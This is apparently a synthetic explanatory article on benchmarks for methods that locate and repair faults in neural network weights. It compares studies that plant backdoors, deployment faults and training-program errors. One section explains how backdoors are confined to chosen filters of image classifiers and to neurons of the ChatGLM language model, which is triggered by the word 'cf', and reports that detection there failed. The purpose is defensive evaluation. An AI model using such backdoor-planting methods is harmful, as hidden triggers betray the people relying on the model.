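# Benchmarks for methods that locate and repair faulty components in neural networks

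## What a locate-and-repair method claims, and what a test must check

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. When a trained network makes mistakes, its developers usually collect more data and train it again. A locate-and-repair method uses fewer resources by searching for the part of the network that causes the mistakes and changing only that part.

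There are many such methods but few fair comparisons of them. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) collects 36 methods for fixing trained networks and runs 16 of them side by side. It groups the methods by whether they target the whole model, single layers or single neurons, the units that make up a layer. Whole-model methods retrain the network on extra or better-chosen data. Neuron-level methods typically locate the suspect neurons first and then search for new weights. The paper also cites an interview study that found practitioners reluctant to use these tools, partly because researchers had tested them on different datasets under different set-ups. The usual remedy is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring rule. For a method that claims to locate faults as well as repair them, the benchmark has to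 check more than whether accuracy went up.

### Networks, training and domain shift

Most networks are chains of layers. A network with n layers computes f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x)) …). The first layer takes the raw input x, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a score for each label. The numbers passed between layers are the network's features. A typical layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed rule, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Early layers are those near the input, and late layers are those near the output.

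During training, an algorithm runs the network on labelled examples, measures the error with a number called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Developers often train a network first on a large dataset (pretraining) and then on a smaller one from the task at hand (fine-tuning). Pretraining is broad when the first dataset is large and varied, as with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. During fine-tuning, developers can also freeze some layers so that only the others change. For example, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained a network on a large source dataset, then fine-tuned one block of layers on a small target dataset and froze everything else.

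A domain shift is a difference between the data that trained a network and the data it later receives. Lee and colleagues distinguish three levels. An input-level shift changes the appearance of the images, for example by adding blur or noise. A feature-level shift changes the kinds of object within a class, as when both datasets have a class "vegetables" but contain different vegetables. An output-level shift changes how features relate to labels, as when hair colour correlates with gender in the training photographs but not in the new ones.

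A component is any part of a network that someone can change without changing the rest. It may be a layer, a single row of a weight matrix, a convolution filter or an attention head. A convolution filter is a small grid of weights that slides across an image. An attention head is one of the parallel units that a transformer, the design behind most language models, uses to combine information from different positions in its input. A fault is a property of one or more components that makes the network give wrong outputs on some inputs.

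Localisation means identifying the component or components responsible for an error. Most methods do this through attribution, which scores each component by its estimated contribution to an output or to an error. Contribution to an output and contribution to an error are different quantities, and some methods compute both. *RepTran* (2026), which adapts search-based repair to transformers, describes two scores for each weight, "forward impact" for its influence on the final output and "gradient loss" for its contribution to the misbehaviour. A weight can have a large forward impact simply because the network needs it to produce correct outputs.

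An edit is a deliberate change to the weights of chosen components, with the rest left alone. A repair is an edit that removes the error without damaging other behaviour.

### A classifier with its colours exchanged

Suppose a two-layer network sorts photographs of tomatoes into ripe and unripe. Its inputs are each photograph's average red, r, and average blue, b, both between 0 and 1. The first layer has a single unit, h = max(0, r − b). The second layer computes the score s = h − 0.2, and the network labels the photograph "ripe" when s is above zero.

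Then someone installs a new image loader that delivers the colours in reverse order, so the first layer now computes max(0, b − r). Nothing crashes, and the network still produces labels.

| Photograph (red, blue) | True label | Score, intact | Score, colours exchanged | Score, first layer edited | Score, last layer edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.1) | ripe | 0.6 | −0.2 (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
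| B (0.5, 0.4) | unripe | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 (wrong) |
| C (0.3, 0.6) | unripe | −0.2 | 0.1 (wrong) | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The edit to the first layer swaps its two weights, from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). This cancels the exchange, so the network returns its old score on every possible photograph, including those not used to make the edit. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that the first layer of a two-layer network can undo any invertible linear change of the input.

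The last layer receives only h. Under the exchange, photographs A and B both have h = 0, so any last layer must give them the same score, although one is ripe and the other is not. The edit in the table, s = 0.1 − h, is about the best possible. It corrects the results for A and C and makes the result for B wrong, so it compensates for the exchange on some photographs but cannot undo it.

The last-layer edit's score depends on both the test set and the first layer. If the test photographs all resemble A and C, the last-layer and first-layer edits both score 100%. If the first layer had contained a second unit, max(0, b − r), the exchange would only have swapped the two units' outputs, and a last layer could have swapped them back without loss.

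*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes reversed colour channels among the faults that arise when engineers move a vision model into a new system. The paper represents a fault as a change τ to the images and a change φ to the stored weights. If the original network with weights θ computes f_θ(x), the faulty deployment computes f_{φ(θ)}(τ(x)). A repair is an additive change Δ to the weights for which f_{φ(θ)+Δ}(τ(x)) = f_θ(x) on the deployment data.

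In the tomato classifier, a faulty loader (τ exchanges the colours, φ does nothing) and a faulty file converter (τ does nothing, φ exchanges the first layer's two weights) produce the same outputs on every photograph, and the same edit fixes both. The definition above places the fault in the first layer in both cases, because the layer's weights are in the wrong order for the numbers that reach them, even though only the converter changed that layer. Testing on photographs cannot show which fault occurred. That requires inspecting the loader or comparing the weights with the original file.

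### Three claims that need different evidence

A paper that reports a successful locate-and-repair method usually states or implies that the named component caused the error (the cause claim), that changing it removes the error (the repair claim), and that changing it works better than changing some other component (the advantage claim). Any of these claims can be true while another is false.

Testing the claim that a component caused an error requires a record of what went wrong. The cleanest evidence comes from two interventions. Restoring only the suspect component to its sound state should remove the error, and restoring everything else should leave the error in place. Both require knowing the sound state, which is rare outside the laboratory, so experimenters plant the faults themselves. An attribution score, however well motivated, is not such evidence because it is only an estimate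 of the component's causal role.

Locating a fault correctly does not guarantee that a method can repair it. Li and colleagues gave a language-model agent faulty vision models to diagnose and edit, and graded the diagnosis separately from the repair. When they had randomly shuffled the input channels of one layer, the agent found the layer but could not reliably work out the order of the channels, which numbered 256 in the convolutional networks. Across the whole study, however, a repair followed 115 of 124 correct diagnoses and none of 13 wrong ones. An AI coding assistant was the only grader, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain.

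Testing the repair claim requires scores from before and after the edit, on inputs not used to make it, and a check that the network still does what it did well before. These results don't show where the fault was. Lee and colleagues took an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, added noise to the weights of one block of layers, and then fine-tuned each block in turn. When the noise was in the last layer, tuning that layer brought accuracy to 91.8%, while tuning the third block, which sits just before it and had no added noise, brought accuracy to 92.0%. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the successful repair that the third block had caused the error. Mistaking the last layer for the source was harder when the noise was in the first block, because tuning that block brought accuracy to 92.5% and tuning the last layer brought it to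 only 33.7%.

The advantage claim is comparative, so testing it requires editing several components with the same method, data and budget. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a successful edit at the suggested place doesn't show whether the edit had to be made there or whether another place would have worked better. Using 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, they tested whether causal tracing predicts where edits work best. Causal tracing adds noise to the question, then scores each layer by how far restoring its original features brings back the right answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing score raised that to 94.8%. The edits replaced true facts with false ones, so the result is evidence about where to change stored knowledge and applies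 only by analogy to where to repair a fault.

However, tracing results can correlate strongly with the success of edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two across the layers of two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation is 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, so a tester has to measure it for each model.

Recent work still treats these claims as one. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, repair image classifiers that react to a hidden trigger or a misleading pattern. They take a corrupted image and its clean version, attribute the difference between the two outputs to the features of each layer, weight the result by the direction of the planned edit, and pick the layer with the highest score. They call that layer the one "most responsible"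 for the misbehaviour, which is a claim about cause. To check it, they edited every layer separately and treated the layer where editing worked best as the true answer. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, their method picked that layer in 80% of the networks. This is decent evidence that the score predicts where an edit will work well, but no evidence that the layer is responsible for the misbehaviour. The misbehaviour came from doctored training images, which could have altered weights in any layer, and nobody knows which layers carry it.

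### Faults in the weights and faults in the training program

Software engineers also use "fault localisation" for a different task. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) divides repair techniques by whether they correct the training program, change the training data or change the trained model's weights. Only techniques that change the weights edit components in the sense used here.

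*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) defines a fault as a mistake in the program that trains the network. Examples include a wrong learning rate (the size of each training step), a wrong activation function (the fixed rule, such as ReLU, that a layer applies to its output), a wrong loss function or a missing layer. A method localises the fault by naming the mistake and repairs it by changing the program and training again. The benchmark contains 25 faults planted by a software tool and nine taken from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow.

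The shared vocabulary can cause confusion, especially because some of these answers include layer numbers. For example, the notation records that the activation function is wrong in layers 1 and 3, but the mistake is in the source code. If a developer trains the tomato classifier with a learning rate that is far too high, both layers can end up with poor weights, and no single component is at fault. You et al. make the same distinction and exclude tools that debug training code from their comparison of model-fixing methods.

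Benchmarks of faulty training programs show that one fault can often be fixed in several ways, and the same is true of faults in a network's weights. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) first marked each tool's answer against the single fix on record. The best average recall, the share of recorded faults that a tool named, was 0.31. It rose to 0.61 when the study also accepted other changes that restored performance equally well. In weights, Lee and colleagues repaired the effects of a noisy last layer by editing the third block. A benchmark for weight faults should therefore credit any successful fix when it scores the repair. When it scores the claim about the cause, it should credit only the place where the experimenter planted the fault, even if edits elsewhere would mask it.

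### The order of work

The experimenter starts with faults whose location and repair are already known, because the cause claim can't be checked without them. The search is scored only on whether the method names the right component. The repair is scored separately, on fresh inputs and with a check for damage elsewhere. To test the advantage claim, the experimenter then edits the located component and its rivals under equal conditions. This comparison can come out against the last layer only if the test includes domain shifts that late edits can't absorb. The last step is to run controls, including networks with no fault, which the method should leave unedited. Li and colleagues mixed 21 such networks in with the faulty ones, and their agent edited none of them.

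## Obtaining faults whose place and cure are known

When a trained network mislabels a photograph, nothing in the network records which weights caused the error. Training adjusts all the weights together, and a weight is right or wrong only in relation to the others. Training the same network twice on the same data produces two networks that perform about equally well but differ in nearly every weight, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Comparing a failing network with a working one would therefore show differences in every layer, most of them harmless.

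Damaging a network on purpose doesn't produce a fault with a known location if the damage can spread. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) needed networks with known faulty neurons for *BDefects4NN*. They could not use TrojAI, an existing collection of deliberately corrupted networks, because its makers had trained every layer on corrupted data, so any neuron could have changed. To know the location, an experimenter has to confine the damage to chosen components or break a sound network with a reversible operation. Related work plants mistakes in the training program, where the cure is the corrected program.

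### Backdoors confined to chosen neurons

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network. The network works normally unless an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, in which case it outputs the label the attacker chose. Its clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary images, and its attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. Xiao and colleagues built 1,654 backdoored image classifiers and published a list of the infected neurons (their term for convolution filters) in each.

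They began with a sound network and ranked the filters in each layer by their contribution to the network's output. A filter's contribution is the change in the network's output F(x) for image x when the filter's own output a is set to zero. The gradient gives a quick approximation, |a · ∂F/∂a|. They then cut each layer's ranking into slices and formed each sub-network to infect from one slice of every layer except the last. The slices were narrow (one or two filters per layer), small (5% of the filters), middle (10%) or large (20%). This gave 55 sub-networks per sound network, ranging from the most to the least important filters.

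The experimenters used four attacks to plant the backdoors. For BadNets, Blended and TrojanNN, they added images containing the trigger and labelled with the attacker's label to the training data, then fine-tuned only the chosen filters and the final classification layer. For SRA, they trained a small separate network to respond to the trigger, replaced the chosen filters with it and cut its links to the rest of the model.

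Combining the 55 sub-networks with four attacks, four architectures and three datasets yields 2,640 candidates. Xiao and colleagues kept a candidate only if zeroing the infected filters' outputs lowered the attack success rate by more than 50 percentage points. About 63% passed. In the infected networks, the attack succeeded on 99.28% of triggered images on average, and clean accuracy was 7.23 points lower than in the sound networks. Zeroing the infected filters' outputs lowered attack success by 88.79 points and clean accuracy by 10.07 points.

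The labels are good but imperfect. The three data-poisoning attacks also changed the final layer, which the list of infected neurons leaves out, so a method that points to that layer gets no credit even though it changed. Silencing is also an imprecise test. On the traffic-sign dataset, silencing all the filters not labelled as infected lowered the success of the data-poisoning attacks by 71 points on average. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the network losing its ability to recognise anything, since clean accuracy fell by 91 points. That is plausible, but it means the test cannot show that those filters play no part in the attacks. Restoring the original weights, first in the infected filters and then in the final layer, would be a more precise test, and the experimenters have those weights.

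Xiao and colleagues scored six localisation criteria by how far the filters each one named overlap with the infected ones. Each infected filter has a weight, which is its share of the backdoor's effect. The score is the total weight of the infected filters that a criterion found, multiplied by the number of infected filters and divided by the number of filters that are infected, named or both. If ten filters of equal weight are infected and a criterion names ten filters, five of them correctly, the weights found add up to 0.5. Fifteen filters are infected, named or both, so the score is 0.5 × 10 / 15, or 33%.

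The table gives the scores on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four architectures. The last row is a calculated estimate of the score for choosing filters at random, with the right number in each layer.

| Criterion | A filter is suspect if | Narrow | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | its weights make it very sensitive to its input | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% |
| ANP | small hostile changes to its weights do great harm | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
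| SLICER | it contributes little on clean images | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| deepmufl | test results shift when it is altered | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| NC | it reacts strongly to a reconstructed trigger | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| FP | it is quiet on clean images | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Random choice | | under 1% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

CLP needs only the weights and takes about six seconds per network. It finds most of a narrow backdoor but falls towards chance as the backdoor widens, while ANP is steadier. Deepmufl and SLICER score higher on larger sub-networks, which Xiao and colleagues describe as greater effectiveness, but random choice also scores higher on them. Deepmufl takes more than six hours per network and never scores far above random choice. FP and NC score low partly because they examine only the second-to-last layer, while the infected filters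 run through the whole network. The other four criteria had an unusual advantage because the experimenters set the number of filters to flag in each layer.

Xiao and colleagues repaired the networks by either removing the suspect filters (pruning) or fine-tuning them on 5% of the clean training data. Averaged over the six criteria, pruning lowered attack success by 40 points and clean accuracy by 15, while fine-tuning lowered them by 41 and 10. They also repaired the networks using the true list of infected filters. On narrow backdoors, pruning those filters lowered attack success by 95 points without lowering clean accuracy. On large ones, it removed the backdoor just as well, but clean accuracy fell by 46 points because pruning removed a fifth of the network. Fine-tuning the same filters lowered attack success by 90 points and slightly raised clean accuracy. A benchmark of planted faults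 therefore has to supply a known repair for each fault as well as its location.

The repair scores can also be close even when localisation differs greatly. On large backdoors, CLP's overlap score was 18.8%, yet fine-tuning the filters it identified lowered attack success by 83 points, close to the 90 points from fine-tuning the filters on the true list.

Evidence on language models is limited. Xiao and colleagues planted a backdoor in a tenth of the neurons in each attention layer of ChatGLM, a model with six billion weights, so that the word "cf" in a film review made the model classify the review as negative. Only one of the six criteria, FP, could be applied, and it scored 0.26%. Pruning the neurons FP selected left attack success at 99.63%. FP was also the weakest criterion on image classifiers, so this result is little evidence of how hard such backdoors are to find.

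This database cannot test whether a method chooses the right layer, because every infected sub-network runs through all the layers except the last. The same procedure would work with slices taken from a single layer, but somebody would have to build those networks.

### Deployment faults with a computable inverse

Li and colleagues break public models with operations they know how to reverse. The models are two image classifiers (the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16), a segmentation model that labels every pixel (DeepLabV3) and a detector that draws boxes around objects (Faster R-CNN). In these deployment faults, the images may arrive rotated, a file converter may store weights in the wrong order, or a program may read the outputs in a different order from the one the model writes.

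Each type of fault has an informed edit, which is the change to the weights that someone who knew exactly what had happened would make. Flipped kernels are the easiest case. A kernel is the grid of weights in a convolution filter, and flipping it twice restores it. If a one-dimensional kernel (1, 2, 5) has been stored as (5, 2, 1), the informed edit adds (−4, 0, 4). Repeating the operation also restores exchanged blocks and box coordinates written in the wrong order.

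If the new system inverts the brightness of the images, the repair can be calculated with a little algebra. Suppose a first-layer unit computes wx + c from a pixel's brightness x, and now receives 1 − x instead. Changing the weight to −w and the constant to c + w restores the original result, because −w(1 − x) + c + w = wx + c. In a convolutional network, this correction is slightly off at the image borders, where the network pads the image with zeros.

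The informed edit shows that a cure exists within the weights. Without it, a failed repair could mean either that the method is weak or that no edit would have worked. Li and colleagues' informed edits restored all of the score lost to the fault, to within 1%, except for rotated images on ResNet-50, where they restored 93% of the loss.

A method that sees only the broken model may be unable to find a cure even when one exists. To undo shuffled channels, for example, it has to estimate their original order by matching each channel to a unit in the previous layer. Reset normalisation statistics are harder to repair. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale features using a mean and a variance stored during training. If a converter overwrites these with zeros and ones, the informed edit restores the original values, but a method with only deployment images can at best approximate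 them. A benchmark should mark such faults separately, because failing to repair them does not show that a method searches poorly.

Li and colleagues score every edit by its recovery:

recovery = (edited score − faulted score) / (fault-free score − faulted score)

A recovery of 1 means the edit restored the fault-free score, 0 means it left the score unchanged, and a negative value means it lowered the score. A model counts as repaired if its recovery is at least 0.8. For example, the detector scores 0.38 without faults, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one instance with flipped kernels in six layers scores 0.08. An edit that raised the score to 0.29 would have a recovery of (0.29 − 0.08) / (0.38 − 0.08) = 0.70, which is below the threshold. The score would have to reach 0.32 for the model to count as repaired.

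Recovery becomes unstable when the fault is small, because the denominator is small. If a fault lowers accuracy from 80.0% to 78.6%, an edit that reaches 79.6% has a recovery of 0.71 and fails, although it is only 0.4 points below the sound model. A small denominator also magnifies harm. When Li and colleagues shuffled only some of the channels in the transformer, fine-tuning the whole network gave a median recovery of −5.05, meaning that it lowered accuracy by a further five times the drop the fault had caused. For this reason, they excluded faults that lowered accuracy by less than one point from some of their counts. A benchmark with mild faults should report the raw scores next to the recovery.

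The next table totals the results for their language-model agent over all 162 runs on faulty models. In 24 of these runs the agent retried transformer cases from an earlier round, and in 12 of them it also received measurements from the sound model. The 24 retries affect the rows for exchanged blocks, partly shuffled channels and the two double faults.

| Fault | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Colour channels reversed | 9 of 9 |
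| Image inverted | 9 of 9 |
| Image rotated by 90° | 6 of 6 |
| Eight rows of weights overwritten with noise | 9 of 9 |
| Weights stored with their axes in the wrong order | 12 of 12 |
| Kernels flipped | 12 of 15 |
| Kernels flipped, then all normalisation statistics re-estimated | 5 of 6 |
| Two neighbouring blocks exchanged | 10 of 15 |
| One layer's input channels shuffled | 7 of 12 |
| Some of one layer's input channels shuffled | 3 of 12 |
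| Normalisation statistics reset | 0 of 3 |
| Class outputs shifted by one place | 3 of 3 |
| Box coordinates in the wrong order | 3 of 3 |
| Score for "background" raised by a constant | 3 of 3 |
| Five further structured faults, such as a reversed sign | 15 of 15 |
| Double fault: image inverted and axes in the wrong order | 15 of 15 |
| Double fault: channels shuffled and a kernel flipped | 2 of 15 |

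The agent nearly always succeeded when identifying the fault was enough to determine how to reverse it. All three failures on flipped kernels were in the detector, whose stored statistics don't match its own activations and so gave the agent no reliable reference for normal behaviour. The agent did worse on shuffled channels, for the reason given above. In the segmentation model, it worked out the channel order in one of three runs and switched off the damaged branch in the other two, with recoveries of 0.27 and 0.29. With reset statistics, it identified the fault every time and reached recoveries between 0.59 and 0.72.

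With both double faults, the agent tended to stop after finding the larger fault, even though the results look like opposites in the table. In one pair, undoing the inverted image alone gave recoveries between 0.92 and 0.97, so runs passed the bar even if the agent missed the second fault. By the study's own grading, the agent found both faults in nine of the 15 runs. In the other pair, the second fault mattered more, and the agent found both in only two runs. A benchmark with double faults should therefore score the search for each fault separately and check that repairing only one falls short of the bar.

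A network with a single fault can also reach the recovery threshold without the cure for that fault. When Li and colleagues reversed the sign of one layer's weights in the segmentation model, fine-tuning the whole network reached a median recovery of 0.91 without anyone identifying the layer.

### Mistakes in the training program, and faults with several fixes

Few public records of faults in training programs can be confirmed, even though developers describe the faults and post the corrections. Humbatova and colleagues drew their real faults from a collection of 58 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. An earlier check had compared the code with the original posts and tested whether the fault appeared and the fix removed it. Only nine programs passed. Humbatova and colleagues added 13 faults that a software tool had planted in working programs.

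Each fault-finding tool is scored on precision, the share of the faults it names that are on record, as well as recall. One of the real programs had four recorded faults: the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the loss function and an activation function. DeepFD, a tool that learned from examples of faulty training runs, named the learning rate, the number of passes and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). Two of these three were on record, so its recall was 2/4 and its precision 2/3.

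In one case, the software tool planted a wrong activation function in a text classifier, but DeepFD identified the optimiser, the loss function and the number of training epochs as faulty. DeepFD scored zero because its diagnosis didn't match the recorded fix, although training for longer with another optimiser might have restored the accuracy just as well.

To find such alternatives, Humbatova and colleagues ran a search called neutrality analysis. Starting from the faulty program, the search changes one setting at a time and trains each variant ten times, because training is partly random. It keeps the variants that do at least as well as the program they came from and continues from the best five, for up to 48 hours. Any variant that performs as well as the recorded fix is also accepted as a fix. The search found an average of 69 alternatives per planted fault and 28 per real fault, though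 it found none for four of the 22 faults. Accepting these alternatives raised DeepFD's recall to 0.61, as mentioned earlier, and its precision to 0.41. With only the recorded fix accepted, no tool had a precision above 0.23.

Some of this gain may be luck, since a longer list of accepted answers is easier to match by chance. DeepFD recognises only five kinds of mistake, and it named an average of 3.2 of them for each of the 13 planted faults. Nine of the faults were of a kind it recognises. DeepFD identified four of these, while naming the same number of kinds at random would have identified 5.4 on average. The sample is tiny, and the result may reflect the use of a single recorded fix more than DeepFD's ability. But a benchmark that accepts several fixes should also score random answers against the same list, so that readers can tell how much of a recall of 0.61 is skill.

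The same caution applies to the recall of 0.91 that Kim and colleagues report for GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 returned a numbered list of possible causes in prose, and the researchers matched it to fault types by hand. Wrong causes on the list do not lower recall, so a longer list can raise it. Some of the real faults also come from public posts that may have been in GPT-4's training data.

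Faults in weights can also have equivalent fixes, sometimes exactly equivalent ones. Suppose a converter shuffles the input channels of one layer. Reordering those channels undoes the fault, but so does shuffling the previous layer's outputs in the same way, provided no other layer uses them. The order of units inside a network is arbitrary, so without the original file you can't tell from the weights which of the two layers the converter changed. This is an exception to the rule that only the planted place counts as the cause. The scorer should accept either layer or leave such faults out of the localisation score.

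### Are planted faults like natural ones?

The main objection to all of these benchmarks is that planted faults may be sharper and more local than natural ones. The training programs provide direct evidence for this. Each of the 13 planted faults is a single mistake, while the nine real programs contain 2.7 recorded mistakes on average.

The rules for selecting faults have a similar effect. Li and colleagues set the strength of each fault at the lowest level that cut the model's score by 15%, or at the highest level available if none did. Their main comparison left out fault types that rarely lowered the score by as much as 10%. When they later included milder faults, the agent declared four transformer models free of faults, although these had lost between 1.4 and 2.6 points of accuracy. Xiao and colleagues discarded 37% of their candidates because silencing the infected filters did not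 weaken the backdoor enough. In some of those, the fault may have depended on the rest of the network, as a natural fault might.

Results depend heavily on how localized the fault is. CLP fell from 82% on narrow backdoors to 19% on large ones, with the networks, data and attacks unchanged. Results also depend on how the experimenter plants the fault. On ResNet-18, ANP's overlap score was 21.9 points lower on average for SRA, which disconnects the infected filters from the rest, than for BadNets, which leaves them connected. A method's score on one kind of planted fault is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another, and presumably a worse predictor of its score on natural faults.

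Li and colleagues concede that their faults are synthetic and cleanly structured, and that their study doesn't show the agent can cope with messier damage. However, converters do flip kernels and reorder channels, so the planted deployment faults are close to natural ones. Xiao and colleagues note that repairs guided by weights also beat repairs guided by activations in other researchers' tests, where the backdoor had been trained into the whole network. This gives some support to the ranking of repairs in the backdoor results, but not to the localisation scores, because no one knows where the backdoors in those tests are located.

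The objection weakens good results more than bad ones. A method that can't find a sharp fault in one layer is unlikely to find a diffuse one, so a failure on planted faults still counts against it. A success shows only that the method works on faults of that kind. An experimenter can partly address the objection by planting progressively broader and weaker faults and reporting where the method stops working.

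The depth of planted faults is harder to make realistic. A rule that always picks the last layer would be right about every output-order fault and wrong about every reversed colour channel, so its average score depends on how many of each the designer included. Nobody knows the natural mix, because the locations of natural errors are unknown. It is therefore sensible to plant the same kind of fault in equal numbers at every depth and report the results for each depth separately. Flipped kernels allow this in most convolutional layers. Random noise, which Lee and colleagues added to single blocks, can be added to any layer, with the original weights as the cure.

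## Scoring the search for the faulty component

When an experimenter has planted the fault, the search is easy to score. The experimenter checks whether the method picked the damaged component and how often a random guess would have been right. Many methods are tested in other ways, usually because nobody knows where the faults in the tested networks are. Some researchers check whether attribution scores predict the effect of switching components off. Others check whether a method picks the layer where an edit works best, or whether it recovers a known mechanism. A method can do well on any of these tests and still be poor at finding faults.

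### Predicting the effect of switching components off

An attribution score estimates how much a component contributes to an output, so an obvious check is to switch the component off, or ablate it, and look at the output. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) uses ablation both to estimate attribution scores and to test them. For one image at a time, its method, COAR (component attribution via regression), sets the weights of a random set of components to zero and records the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin is positive when the network classifies the image correctly.

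After many such trials, COAR fits a linear model to the results. Write Cᵢ for the i-th random set and f(z, Cᵢ) for the margin on image z with that set switched off. COAR gives each component j a coefficient wⱼ and chooses the coefficients, together with a constant b, to minimise

Σᵢ ( b + Σⱼ wⱼ − f(z, Cᵢ) )²

where the inner sum runs over the components left on. The coefficient wⱼ is the component's attribution score. It estimates how far the margin falls when component j goes off.

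For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the components are 22,720 convolution filters. Shah and colleagues used 100,000 random sets, each containing 5% of the filters (1,136). To test the fitted model, they drew new random sets, predicted the margin for each, and measured the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual margins. The correlation is 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The table gives the average correlation over test images for COAR and two simpler methods. Leave-one-out switches off one component at a time and uses the change in the margin as that component's score. Gradient-times-parameter approximates that change from the gradient, without switching anything off.

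| Network and components | Share switched off | COAR | Leave-one-out | Gradient-times-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| | 15% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| | 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | 10% | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

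Two further methods, which score components by adding up gradients along a path between two inputs, never got above 0.11.

Leave-one-out does worse than COAR partly because networks contain redundant components. Suppose the margin is 1 when at least one of two filters is on and 0 when both are off. Switching off either filter alone doesn't change the margin, so leave-one-out scores both at zero. If COAR is fitted to all four on/off combinations in equal numbers, it gives each filter a coefficient of 0.5 and sets the constant to 0.25. It then predicts margins of 1.25 with both filters on, 0.75 with one on and 0.25 with neither. None of these predictions is exact, but their correlation with the true margins is 0.82.

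A correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions account for only about 42% of the variation in the margin (0.65 squared). Averaging over random sets can also hide errors that matter for fault-finding. A single faulty filter is switched off in only one random set in twenty, along with more than a thousand others. If its effect is small compared with theirs, COAR could misjudge it completely and the correlation would barely change.

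Ablation also pushes the network's activations (the numbers its units output) off their usual range. A filter with zero weights still feeds the next layer, but its output may be a value that never occurred in training. Suppose a filter's output h normally lies between 4 and 6, and a unit in the next layer computes max(0, h − 3), which gives values between 1 and 3. Setting the filter to zero holds the unit at 0, so every later layer receives input unlike any in training. Fixing the filter at its average of 5 would remove the same information about the image but leave the unit at an ordinary value of 2. The two ablations can therefore have very different effects on the network's output. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and define their aim as predicting the effect of the shift that an ablation causes. They report that COAR also works with other kinds of ablation, but the scores still depend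 on the kind chosen.

A method that predicted the effect of every ablation perfectly would still miss some faults. In the tomato classifier with exchanged colours, the first layer outputs 0 for photograph A, so the network calls a ripe tomato unripe. Switching that layer off also gives 0, so the ablation changes nothing for this photograph and an accurate score for the faulty layer would be zero. Testing the cause claim requires comparing the faulty component with a working one, which ablation does not do. Shah and colleagues also use COAR's scores to choose filters whose removal corrects an error, but that tests the repair claim.

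### Agreement with the best layer to edit

Yang and colleagues score the search against the results of editing. As described earlier, they attribute the difference between a corrupted image and its clean version to each layer's features, and pick the layer with the highest score. The score follows from the form of their edit, which treats a layer's weights W as a memory. An input pattern k, called the key, produces an output pattern v = Wk, called the value. If k* is the key that a corrupted image produces, the edit changes the weights so that k* leads to the value the clean image would have produced:

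W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here C = KKᵀ summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and Λ is a vector that the method solves for. For any other key k, the edit changes the layer's output by Λ multiplied by the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k. That number is small for keys that have little in common with k*, so the edit has little effect on other behaviour.

Let Δ be the gap between the network's outputs on the clean and corrupted images. A small edit of this kind in layer l, with step size η, changes the gap to approximately Δ − ηG_l. G_l measures how quickly editing layer l closes the gap, so to a first approximation the best layer to edit is the one with the largest G_l.

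Yang and colleagues estimate G_l with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients while one input turns gradually into another. For feature i of layer l, the attribution is

Mᵢ = (clean value − corrupted value) × (average gradient of the output with respect to the feature)

with the average taken along the straight path from the corrupted image to the clean one. Suppose a layer has two features, and removing the trigger changes them from (4, 1) to (1, 1). If each unit of the first feature adds 0.5 to the score for the attacker's label all along the path, the attributions are −1.5 and 0. They add up to the whole change in the output. This holds for every layer, so the attributions of different layers are on the same scale, but their totals are equal and can't rank the layers.

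The ranking combines the attributions with the editing direction. The score is the size of the matrix M(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a single position in an image, this is the length of the vector M multiplied by the length of C⁻¹k*. M is longer when the attribution is concentrated on a few features. For example, an attribution that totals 1 has length 0.1 if it is spread evenly over 100 features and length 1 if it is all on one feature. This could favour late layers, because each stage of a ResNet-18 has half as many feature values as the stage before it. The length of C⁻¹k* may offset this tendency or add to it, and finding out which requires testing the score on faults planted at every depth.

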